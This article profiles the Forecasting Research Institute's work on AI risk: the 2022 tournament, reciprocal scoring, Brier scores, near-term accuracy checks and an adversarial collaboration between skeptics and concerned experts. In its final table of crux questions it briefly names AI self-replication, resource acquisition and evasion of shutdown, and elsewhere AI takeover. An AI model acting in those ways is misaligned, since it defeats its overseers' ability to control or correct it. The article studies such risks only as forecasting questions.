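# Josh Rosenberg and the structured forecasting of AI risk

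## Who is Josh Rosenberg, and how does his institute turn opinions about AI into forecasts?

Josh Rosenberg is chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a US nonprofit that asks specialists and skilled generalist forecasters to put probabilities on hard questions about the future. Most of its money goes to work on artificial intelligence, including how fast the technology will improve, how it will affect the economy, and how likely it is to kill a great many people. FRI collects these judgments under fixed rules, rewards accuracy where it can measure it, and studies why the forecasters disagree.

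### Rosenberg and the institute

Rosenberg came to forecasting from charity evaluation at GiveWell, which looks for charities with good evidence that they help the global poor. His posts on GiveWell's blog (*All posts by Josh Rosenberg*) include a review of how its 2015 results compared with its plans. By early 2017 he was a senior research analyst there. GiveWell had begun to record probabilities for events relevant to its grants so that staff could check their accuracy later. Rosenberg led the investigation of one grant that included such forecasts.

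Rosenberg was helping the future founders of the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) before it existed. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), a plan for forecasting tournaments about threats to human survival, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock thank him for extensive support with the research. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) followed that summer. When FRI was later announced, Rosenberg was on its core team of six, and he describes himself as a co-founder with Philip Tetlock and others.

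Tetlock, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, is FRI's chief scientist, and the institute grew out of his decades of research on who predicts well and why. Ezra Karger, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, directs research. Rosenberg runs the organisation. He also managed the analysis behind Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* and is listed first on FRI's 2023 study of why people disagree about AI risk. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* introduced that study.

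In its founding announcement, the institute planned to fill gaps in the science of forecasting, such as how to handle very unlikely events and outcomes that nobody will observe for decades. It also planned to make forecasts useful to decision-makers.

Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, has paid for much of this work. It supported planning by Tetlock in October 2021 and then recommended $6.3 million over three years, according to its *Forecasting Research Institute Science of Forecasting*. Its *Forecasting Research Institute* (2025) records a further grant of $10.08 million over three years in February 2025, and its *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel* lists another $1.07 million for a panel of AI experts. Open Philanthropy has also commissioned research from FRI to guide its own giving.

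### Superforecasters

FRI's studies usually compare domain experts with superforecasters, generalists who earned the name through high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, funded the best known of these tournaments between 2011 and 2015. The tournament questions were mostly geopolitical and resolved within about two years. Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* accordingly describes superforecasters as accurate "over short time horizons". Superforecaster status doesn't depend on knowledge of machine learning, and nobody has yet earned it on questions that took fifty years to resolve.

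Superforecasters do seem to be better at ordinary forecasting, and they work harder at it. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) gave 17 superforecasters and 423 members of an online survey pool the same ten questions, under the same scoring rule, about topics such as Covid cases, oil prices and the weather later that month. The superforecasters were clearly more accurate on the study's main measure. They also spent a median of 135 minutes on the survey, compared with 41 for the online group, and received a higher fee, so the experiment cannot separate talent from effort.

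### From an opinion to a score

No event can refute the claim that "AI could be catastrophic." To turn it into a forecast, FRI specifies an outcome, a date and a rule for deciding whether the outcome occurred. In the XPT, an AI catastrophe meant an AI-caused event in which more than 10% of living humans die within five years. Two people who both call the risk "serious" may discover, when they give probabilities, that one means 1% and the other 30%.

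The rule leaves out any outcome that researchers cannot define. For the 2023 study, FRI's researchers considered counting a permanent dystopia as an existential catastrophe, but they could not write satisfactory criteria for recognising one, so they counted only extinction and unrecoverable collapse. A forecaster who mainly fears that AI will control the world without depopulating it will therefore give a forecast that understates that fear.

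FRI generally reports a group's view as the median, the answer with half the group above it and half below. Suppose five people say 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 3% and 40%. The median is 1%, while the mean is about 9%, nearly all of it due to one person. The median keeps a single extreme answer from deciding the result, but it also hides that someone said 40%, which may be what a reader most wants to know when the question is about survival. The median does well on accuracy. In Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the XPT's median forecasts beat the typical individual by about one standard deviation.

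Once a question has resolved, the usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question it is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the probability that the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better. If the event happens, a forecast of 10% scores (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81, and a forecast of 25% scores (0.25 − 1)² = 0.5625. If it does not happen, the 10% forecast does better, scoring 0.01 against 0.0625 for the 25% forecast.

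Because the rule squares each error, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance is 25%. If she reports 25%, her expected score is 0.25 × 0.5625 + 0.75 × 0.0625, or 0.1875. If she reports 10% to look level-headed, her expected score worsens to 0.21. Statisticians call a rule with this property "proper".

A single score is very weak evidence of skill, however, because a 10% forecast is compatible with either outcome. Metaculus, a large public forecasting platform, explains in its *FAQ* that scores become a better guide to skill as they accumulate over many topics and a long period. Scores also depend on how hard the questions were. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* gives the example of predicting that the sun will rise, where a perfect record is unimpressive. Comparisons are therefore fair only between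 people who answered the same questions.

### Scoring a question about 2100

All of this fails for the question that matters most here, whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100. No one can pay a forecaster in 2022 for a result that arrives in 2100, and no one will be able to score the forecast if humans go extinct. The forecaster also gets no feedback to learn from in the meantime.

Waiting for the outcome would not fix the method either. If no catastrophe happens by 2100, someone who said 1% will score 0.0001 and someone who said 5% will score 0.0025. That gap of 0.0024 is about what a forecaster gains by saying 49.75% instead of 50% on an ordinary question that resolves "no". Yet the difference between 1% and 5% could determine how much a government spends on prevention.

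Karger, Monrad and colleagues proposed reciprocal scoring, which scores forecasts against other people's forecasts when the actual outcome is unavailable. The organiser recruits people with strong forecasting records, divides them into two separate teams, and asks each person to predict the other team's median forecast. The prize shrinks with the square of the distance between the prediction and that median, and participants get feedback within days.

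The paper uses an example to show how this method can produce honest estimates of the world and not just guesses about colleagues. Three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can answer 0 with no effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and all three win a prize if their answers match. Once they all give the same answer, none of them gains by changing it, even if that answer is 0. But if Anna always does the serious modelling, Bob and Charlie know that somebody in the group does, and everyone expects such modelling to lead to the same number, then Bob and Charlie can win only by doing it too.

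Every step of that depends on careful people converging on one answer. On AI risk, careful people have conspicuously failed to do so.

The paper's more formal model shows what happens when they do not. A forecaster cares about being right, with weight α, and about matching the others, with weight π, which the size of the prize determines. Her best report is a weighted average:

f = (α × her own estimate of the truth + π × her estimate of the others' average) / (α + π)

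If she thinks the others are unbiased, the two estimates coincide and she reports what she believes. But if her own estimate is 2%, she expects the other team to say 10%, and π is three times α, she should report 8%. A larger prize makes her work harder, but it also pulls her report further from her own view. The method's main weakness is therefore that it can reward knowing one's own group well.

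Karger and colleagues acknowledge the problem but reply that there is little reason to expect bias from a panel of people with proven records. That is a fair answer for questions like those on which the panel earned its record. For AI extinction, it assumes that skill at two-year geopolitical questions carries over to an unprecedented technology, which is the point in dispute. Karger and colleagues also list other ways the method could fail and offer more practical remedies for them. Forecasters might suppress private information that the other team lacks, so teams should be large. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding the same fact, the chance that all of them miss it is about 0.5%. Anonymity makes it harder for friends on opposite teams to collude, and requiring forecasters to contribute to team discussion discourages laziness.

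The study with the ten short-run questions provides some experimental support for scoring forecasters against a panel. The researchers randomly assigned 1,284 online participants to three groups. One competed for prizes on the Brier score, another (the reciprocal group) competed on closeness to a panel of superforecasters, and a control group knew that accuracy would earn them nothing. On a standardised scale where lower is better, median error was −0.53 for the Brier group, −0.52 for the reciprocal group and −0.34 for the controls. On a second measure, which used each person's full range of estimates, the reciprocal group did slightly but significantly worse than the Brier group. So on these questions, scoring against the panel produced nearly as accurate forecasts as the Brier score. But the questions resolved in under four weeks and most had public data, so one would expect a panel's median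 to be close to the truth.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock call objective scores the gold standard and scores of this type the silver standard, which they advise treating with caution. They propose pairing each question about the distant future with a reciprocal one, and adding clusters of short-run indicators that can show which long-run view is doing better.

### The argument for giving policymakers numbers

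Rosenberg's fullest public defence of this work is *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop*, a reply to the essay *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*. In that essay, a former top-ranked player on the prediction market Manifold estimated that effective altruist donors had spent nearly $100 million on forecasting and asked what decisions had improved as a result. Rosenberg conceded that the impact of forecasting research "has been far from the dream I've long had for it".

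Rosenberg's central argument is that forecasts already influence AI policy, whether or not anyone checks them. People choose careers based on predicted dates for transformative AI, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has built policy outreach around his own prediction. Since "many people are making very intense claims", Rosenberg wants those claims stated in a form that can later be proved wrong. He gives the example of economic policy. Governments will probably spend billions responding to AI's effects on work, and they listen to economists, who mostly expect gradual change. Some AI researchers think the economists are badly mistaken. If both groups record their expectations now, governments will have some evidence in a few years about which group to believe.

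He also argues that prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, give traders little reason to bet on distant or unlikely events and an incentive to keep their reasoning private. Forecasting platforms, in his view, rarely attract the experts governments like to cite. He says decision-makers find it most useful to know how much a given policy would change a risk, and that neither tool is good at forecasting this.

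Karger and colleagues use Covid mask mandates to explain why such forecasts are harder to obtain than they look. When forecasters are asked how many deaths to expect if a government imposes a mandate and how many if it does not, the mandate may appear to increase deaths, because governments impose mandates when an epidemic is already bad. The researchers propose asking what would happen if the policy took effect immediately with everything else unchanged, and comparing the answer with a baseline forecast.

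FRI has since applied conditional questions to AI and biology. It surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters for *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI systems reached certain levels of skill, such as matching expert teams at troubleshooting virology experiments. Respondents expected two safeguards together to bring the risk close to its original level. An official who doubts the 0.3% figure can still use the survey to compare the risk with and without those safeguards.

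It is difficult for outsiders to judge how much officials use it. Rosenberg says that FRI has informed AI companies' policies on when to scale up their models and has advised senior US national security officials, but that he cannot publish most of the details. The XPT helped prompt a Coefficient Giving call for better AI benchmarks, which is a modest effect but his clearest public example. One reader replied that superforecasters are wrong about extinction, so advice based on their forecasts may have made company policies worse.

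That reply touches on the more general objection of false precision. "1% by 2100" looks like a measurement, and a reader may trust it like a weather forecast, which has thousands of checked predictions behind it, even though the long-range AI figure has none. Karger accepts much of this objection. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris (2024) published as *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, he said that researchers do not know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events and that the true risks could be higher or lower than the tournament's figures. He also granted that policymakers will hesitate to rely on a "black box number" from strangers without an explanation of the mechanism behind it.

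Karger defends such forecasts by arguing that people who debate AI policy already assume some level of risk but seldom state it, and that a published figure gives them something to disagree with. He compares the forecasts to the surveys of expected inflation that economists have run since the 1960s, which are useful partly because they show how beliefs change. The comparison is limited because inflation forecasters can check their predictions against the actual rate every year and learn from their errors.

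The defence works best for comparisons between groups, between years, or between worlds with and without a safeguard. It is weakest when an analyst multiplies the absolute figure by eight billion lives, since a fivefold error in the probability becomes a fivefold error in the answer. When Rosenberg discussed the biology study publicly, he made the safer kind of claim. He told *TIME*, in an article that Wish Pittsburgh reposted, that near-term AI "could meaningfully increase the risk of a human-caused epidemic", which is a claim about direction and doesn't depend on the exact figures. More awkwardly, the same article reports that most of the forecasters did not expect AI to beat human experts on the virology test until after 2030, though it had already done so.

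Rosenberg says he is "underwhelmed" by both experts' and superforecasters' forecasts of AI capabilities, which have often underestimated progress. He thinks documenting the error was useful, but he would rather be able to tell policymakers which forecasters to trust, and FRI is still trying to identify them.

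## What did the 2022 tournament find, and how have its forecasts held up?

The XPT ran from June to October 2022 and produced FRI's best-known numbers. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Before then, people often took such numbers from the philosopher Toby Ord's personal estimates of the risks to humanity in *The Precipice*. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he and Tetlock could find no systematic attempt to ask a large group these questions, so they applied for a grant to do it in summer 2021.

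### How the tournament worked

FRI recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. (Hadshar's post on the AI results, written with FRI in a project that Rosenberg managed, gives the totals as 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but its tables count 88 superforecasters.) To find experts, FRI wrote to people in academic labs, companies and think tanks and asked its contacts to forward the invitation. About 500 people applied, and analysts used their publication records and work history to decide who was an expert in what. About 30 of the participating experts specialised in AI, and only about ten in nuclear risk.

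Participants first forecast alone. They then joined teams made up of either superforecasters or experts, with experts from every field mixed together, and revised their forecasts after discussion. Next, the organisers merged these teams so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other. In the last stage, each team read other teams' forecasts and could revise once more. Participants explained their reasoning throughout, writing more than five million words in total.

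The tournament had 59 questions. Everyone forecast the main risks, and each person also received a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions on subjects such as AI progress and the state of democracy. Teammates voted on whose comments and explanations were most useful, and FRI paid the winners. It also set money aside for bonuses in 2024 and 2030, based on the accuracy of the shorter-run forecasts.

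For questions about the distant future, FRI used reciprocal scoring, which paid participants for how well they predicted the other forecasters' answers, not for their own forecasts. Hadshar lists incentives among the tournament's advantages over ordinary expert surveys, but the figures FRI reports for 2100 are mostly participants' own forecasts, which Karger describes as unincentivised.

### The forecasts

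The table gives the median forecasts for AI. Extinction includes any fall in the population below 5,000, and catastrophe has the same 10% threshold as before.

| AI risk | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
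| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts and superforecasters disagreed most, in relative terms, about the near future. The experts' probability of extinction was 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, about 37 times for 2050 and 8 times for 2100. The outcome in 2030 will do little to show which group was right, however, because the experts' one in 5,000 and the superforecasters' one in a million both mean that humanity will almost certainly survive the decade.

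Both groups thought catastrophe was several times more likely than extinction. Participants who doubted extinction pointed out how hard it would be to kill everyone, including millions of people in remote places whom an AI would have little reason to pursue. Others replied that an AI could use pathogens, nuclear weapons or technologies that do not yet exist, and might only need to succeed once.

The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to kill everyone by then.

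| Risk by 2100 | Catastrophe (superforecasters) | Extinction (superforecasters) | Extinction (experts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Pathogens, natural and engineered | 1.8% | 0.012% | – |
| Asteroids and other non-human causes | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 0.004% |
| Any cause | 9% | 1% | 6% |

The experts' median forecast for catastrophe from any cause was 20%. Participants forecast the totals separately, so the figures for individual risks don't add up to them. FRI left engineered pathogens out of the main tournament because its funders worried about spreading dangerous information. It asked about them in a survey afterwards.

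Karger points out that superforecasters and experts agree almost exactly on the risk from asteroids and similar hazards. If experts simply exaggerated every small probability, they should have exaggerated this one too. The agreement suggests that the two groups reach similar answers when there is a historical base rate and disagree when there isn't. Participants who gave high figures for AI also tended to give high figures for pathogens and nuclear weapons, which is some evidence of general pessimism. Karger thinks they may see the world as fragile, or may expect AI to make the other dangers worse.

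The groups were closer on what AI would be able to do. FRI asked when an advanced AI system, defined by a long list of capabilities, would exist. The median answer was 2046 among experts and 2060 among superforecasters. Experts expected AI to have written three *New York Times* bestsellers by 2038, and superforecasters expected this by 2050. The groups disagreed far more about the economy. Experts gave a 25% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2% to 3%.

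They nevertheless wanted more work on AI risk. When FRI asked how participants would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the threats, both groups gave AI the largest share. Superforecasters departed from this only when dividing an imaginary $50 billion in a world that was spending nothing on any of these risks. In the survey after the tournament, they put nuclear weapons first and AI second.

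The gap between the two groups is a practical problem for an analyst who needs a number. In *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), Matt Clancy treated the tournament's forecasts as the best available evidence on biological catastrophe, and his results depended heavily on which group's forecasts he used. Karger advises running such a calculation with both sets of forecasts and being less confident in the answer if it changes.

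### Do timelines or forecasting skill explain the gap?

The superforecasters expected powerful AI later than the AI experts did, but this explains only a little of their disagreement about extinction risk. After the tournament, FRI asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive by 2070. It defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or that transforms the world just as profoundly. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. (The starting figures differ from those in the table because not everyone took this survey.) The experts' estimate was about nine times the superforecasters' without the assumption and six times with it.

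Even the fourfold rise among superforecasters is uncertain, because the two questions differed. In the tournament, FRI asked about extinction caused by AI, while the later question covered human extinction without naming a cause. The superforecasters had already put extinction from all causes at 1%.

Hadshar also reports forecasts from the fifth of participants who best predicted others' forecasts. The 16 superforecasters in this group gave a median of 0.088% for extinction caused by AI by 2100. The AI experts in the group gave 0.24%, less than a tenth of the figure for all AI experts, and put the risk of catastrophe at 3%, compared with 12% for all AI experts. If people who are good at predicting others' forecasts are also good at forecasting the distant future, the true risk is probably lower than the headline medians.

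That assumption is very uncertain, and there were only five AI experts in the set. The superforecasters' higher scores also came entirely from predicting other superforecasters, since both groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a small community and have discussed forecasts with one another at length, so they may simply know their colleagues. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed account of the tournament, also reports that the participants most convinced of AI risk overestimated how worried other people were. Under reciprocal scoring, that mistake lowers their scores whether or not they are right about AI.

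### Other estimates

The obvious comparison is with surveys by AI Impacts, a research group that questions people who have published in leading AI conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports the group's 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. Of these, 1,321 answered one version of the risk question, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 but had not released the results when it published its FAQ on the survey's methods.

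AI Impacts' 5% answers a broader question than the XPT experts' 3%. AI Impacts set no deadline and counted permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity as well as extinction, so its figure includes scenarios in which AI takes control but leaves people alive. Given these differences, the two groups of AI specialists roughly agree.

The superforecasters' estimates are unusually low, though not the lowest. Hadshar collects estimates that range from Ord's 10% for an existential catastrophe by 2120 to 0.0005% for extinction by the same year. Forecasters on Metaculus put AI extinction by 2100 at 1.9%, five times the superforecasters' figure. One reader of FRI's announcement noted that Metaculus had also done well in the forecasting contests run by Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten. So forecasters with a good short-run record don't always give very low estimates.

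How respondents are recruited can matter more than any of this. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes a survey in which the audience at a Harvard event answered a question adapted from AI Impacts. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40–60% band. People who choose to spend an evening on AI risk are unlikely to be typical, and the researchers name self-selection as a likely reason for the difference.

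Surveys of attitudes to policy are easier to compare, but little can be inferred from them about probabilities. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. A person could hold that view whether they put the risk at 1% or 20%.

### Who took part, and how FRI asked

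The XPT has a recruitment problem of its own. About 42% of its experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Concern about AI extinction is common in that movement, so some of the difference between the groups' forecasts may reflect their social circles. Karger accepts the criticism, calling the participants a "convenience sample" and saying the experts were perhaps younger than people would expect. He would prefer to start from a defined population, as AI Impacts does.

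He also points out that selection could have worked in the other direction, because the most alarmed experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to spend months forecasting them. Three superforecasters told him they would not take part because they thought the experts were wrong and the risks were not real, so the sample may have lost some of its lowest estimates. Karger is reassured that the XPT experts' figures are similar to those in earlier research. That is reasonable for AI, where AI Impacts reached a comparable answer from a much larger sample, but the people who answer surveys about AI risk may be unusual too.

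It is also hard to say which kind of expert to choose. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey in which the AI experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least worried. Learning the arguments may make people worried, in which case a sample full of effective altruists is well informed, or people who are already worried may be more likely to learn the arguments.

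Dropout was also high, at 51% among experts and 19% among superforecasters, as one reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement pointed out. Karger considers this a serious problem for measuring how far people changed their minds, but not for the overall estimates, because those who stayed hardly changed their forecasts.

The most troubling evidence comes from a survey of several hundred members of the public, whom FRI recruited through Prolific, an online survey platform. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%, between the superforecasters' answer and the experts'. FRI then showed the same people eight or ten known probabilities of rare events and asked again. The median fell to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower.

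FRI had both switched from percentages to odds and used a new list of examples, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these two changes. Readers of the announcement mostly attributed the drop to the switch to odds. People rarely see percentages below 1 in daily life, whereas odds of one in a million are familiar from lotteries. In a follow-up, FRI removed the lowest examples from the list, and several respondents chose the lowest one left. They apparently meant "extremely unlikely" and had no particular number in mind.

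An FRI employee, writing in a personal capacity, replied that the effect was probably smaller in the tournament, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to thinking in probabilities. A critic answered that even a much smaller effect could produce a thousandfold error. Neither could settle the question, because FRI had not tried the other format on experts or superforecasters, and it still had not as of Karger's 2024 interview. The objection weakens the absolute figures more than the gap between the groups, unless the format affects one group much more than the other, which the employee's reply gives some reason to suspect.

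Two reviewers assessed the working paper for the Unjournal, which publishes open evaluations of research, in *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024) and *Evaluation 2*. The Unjournal later had the AI model Claude compare their comments with the version published in a journal. *Deep Analysis*, the resulting comparison, lists data sharing, the framing of the questions and the choice of experts among the areas for improvement. According to the comparison, some revisions might reflect the reviews, but the researchers had not adopted several larger suggestions, such as more statistical metrics and inference. The Unjournal acknowledged that Claude or the reviewers could be mistaken and invited the researchers to respond.

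### The first 38 results

By the middle of 2025 FRI could check some of the forecasts against events. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 resolved questions on AI, climate technology, and nuclear and biological weapons. (FRI gives the total as 172, presumably because it counts each date as a separate question.)

Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probabilities they assigned to the actual outcomes on four tests: MATH, which consists of competition problems; MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects; QuALITY, which tests comprehension of long texts; and the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

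| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better than the superforecasters on all four, but still did poorly. Scored as answers to a yes-or-no question, the experts' 8.6% forecast for the Olympiad earns a Brier score of 0.84 and the superforecasters' 2.3% earns 0.95, where 1 is the worst possible. The four results are not independent tests of the two groups, because language models improved faster than either group expected, and that probably explains all four.

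On climate technology, by contrast, both groups overestimated progress. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.60 million from experts and 0.32 million from superforecasters. In both fields the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, so their forecasts were more accurate on AI, where progress was fast, and less accurate on climate technology, where it was slow.

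Across all the questions, the groups were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. They did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But the typical participant was less accurate than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and another that extended the existing trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that such rules work well for many of the questions, which were about rare events that did not occur or quantities that change slowly. There was weak evidence that the median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than the no-change rule, but it was not more accurate than the trend rule.

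FRI sorted participants into four groups by short-run accuracy, compared their estimates of long-term risk, and found almost no relationship. The correlations between accuracy and the various risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Although superforecasters underestimated AI, this result gives little reason to conclude that they also underestimated its dangers.

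Karger had expected an inconclusive result. FRI had already compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried, and found that their short-run forecasts were about the same. If two people agree about next year's benchmark scores but differ tenfold on the probability of extinction, the scores cannot show which of them is right about extinction.

Whether AI causes a catastrophe also depends on more than its mathematical ability. Participants argued about whether developers can make advanced systems safe, whether people will give them control of important things, and whether regulation will work. A superforecaster could have predicted the Olympiad result correctly and still expected governments to keep dangerous systems out of use. The survey about AGI supports this reading, because even when superforecasters assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070, their median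 probability of extinction was 1%, half the AI experts' median without that assumption.

The missing correlation equally weakens the case for preferring the superforecasters' 0.38% because of their record. In this tournament, short-run accuracy was no more associated with low estimates of risk than with high ones. A real link could still exist, since there were only 38 questions, only some of them were about AI, and noise in the accuracy scores would tend to hide it.

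More questions resolve in 2030. They include the share of US output that comes from software and information services, the share of adults in rich countries who are in the labour force, and whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that last outcome a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%.

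## Why did months of debate leave the two groups apart?

Karger and colleagues report that after four months of discussion in the XPT, neither the superforecasters nor the specialists had materially changed the other side's views, even though the tournament offered prizes for useful comments.

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues quote several of the explanations that readers and participants offered. Scott Alexander suspected that many participants were new to the arguments about AI extinction, and that a couple of months, shared with a dozen other questions, was too little time to absorb them. Damien Laird noticed that teams posted fewer comments as the tournament went on, and about half of the experts dropped out. Peter McCluskey, a participant, saw nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. He also admitted that he had been unprepared to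 argue with intelligent people who thought recent AI progress was mostly hype.

If these critics were right, more time with better-informed opponents should have brought the groups together. FRI tried this in April and May 2023.

### Eight weeks of argument

The study was an adversarial collaboration, a format in which opponents must describe each other's views fairly and look together for evidence that would change their minds. FRI recruited 11 skeptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, who had all put the risk of AI extinction below 1% in the XPT. It also recruited 11 concerned experts it expected to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%. Open Philanthropy funded the work, and its staff recommended the first candidates for the concerned group. FRI then searched more widely among AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject.

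The skeptics began with a reading list on AI risk and later questioned specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. The two summarised each other's views and looked for questions that might settle their disagreement. FRI staff moderated about 35 of these calls. The debate also continued on an online forum. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

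The skeptics' median probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The rise in the skeptics' median may not reflect persuasion, because their mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%.

Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three attributed their change to the response of governments and the public to AI, which had grown after OpenAI released GPT-4 that spring. One had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arose, one had moved some probability from extinction to an AI takeover that people survive, and one gave no reason. Much of the five-point fall therefore probably had little to do with the skeptics' arguments.

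Rosenberg and Karger (2025) later published a version of the study in the journal *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*. The subtitle, which had referred to the "potential and pitfalls" of adversarial collaboration, now refers to its "limits".

### Did the groups understand each other?

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain much of the disagreement. At the end, FRI asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side, and each group's description of the other side's arguments mostly matched what that side had written. The concerned participants could give the skeptics' arguments that killing everyone is hard and that the case for AI risk is largely theoretical, while the skeptics understood the concerns that alignment, or making an AI pursue the aims its developers intend, is an unsolved problem and that competition discourages caution.

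The skeptics' version of the concerned group's list did not fully match the original. When the Forecasting Research Institute posted a summary of the study on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader noticed that the skeptics' version had nothing like the original's first claim, that many things must go right for humanity to survive.

Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against poor engagement as an explanation for the lasting disagreement "moderate" in one place and "strong" in another. "Moderate" is more accurate, partly because they chose skeptics who had already kept low estimates through the XPT.

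One commenter on the forum thought that if a long argument doesn't persuade careful people with good forecasting records, its supporters should trust it less. Others replied that FRI had picked these people for their skepticism, and that several of the concerned participants had equally good records. One of the two domain experts among the skeptics thought the result was still informative, since closer study could have exposed flaws in the skeptics' thinking and raised their estimates by a few points. That seems right, though a typical superforecaster might have responded differently.

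### Would events by 2030 change their minds?

The groups may also have disagreed because they expected different things from the next few years. In that case, they should agree much more once they know what 2030 looks like. FRI and the participants suggested about 250 possible cruxes, nearer-term questions whose answers would change someone's view of the long-term risk. Participants spent about ten minutes each on 33 of these and about an hour each on four. For each question, they estimated how likely the event was and how likely existential catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers used these answers to calculate each person's estimate of the risk if the event did not happen, since the two conditional estimates, weighted by the probability of each outcome, must average to the person's current estimate.

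To rank the questions, FRI calculated the value of information (VOI), which is how much a person should expect the answer to change her belief. It starts with a measure of the distance between a new belief p and an old belief q, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(p, q) = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

VOI is the average of this distance over the two possible answers. If c is the probability that the crux event happens, then:

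VOI = c × D(belief if it happens, current belief) + (1 − c) × D(belief if it does not, current belief)

The base-10 logarithms give weight to proportional changes in probability. Rosenberg and colleagues think a move from 0.1% to 0.2% is often more significant than one from 15% to 18%.

Suppose a concerned participant puts the risk at 25% and thinks there is a 20% chance of some reassuring event. If it happens, her estimate will fall to 6.2%, and if not, it will rise to 29.7%. The distances are 0.0536 and 0.0025, so the VOI is 0.2 × 0.0536 + 0.8 × 0.0025, or about 0.0127. A perfect oracle that told her whether AI will cause a catastrophe would have a VOI of 0.244, so the crux is worth about 5% as much as the oracle. That was typical for a concerned participant's best question, while the median skeptic's best question was worth nearly 10% as much as an oracle.

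People in the same group often favoured different questions, so the figures for any single question are lower. The table gives the median for several questions as a percentage of the maximum.

| Event by 2030 | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| The median XPT superforecaster puts AI extinction risk at 5% or more | 1.15% | 0.43% |
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 0.90% | 1.35% |
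| Top superforecasters are over 90% sure that technology able to cause human extinction will exist by 2100 | 0.45% | 0% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 0% | 2.43% |
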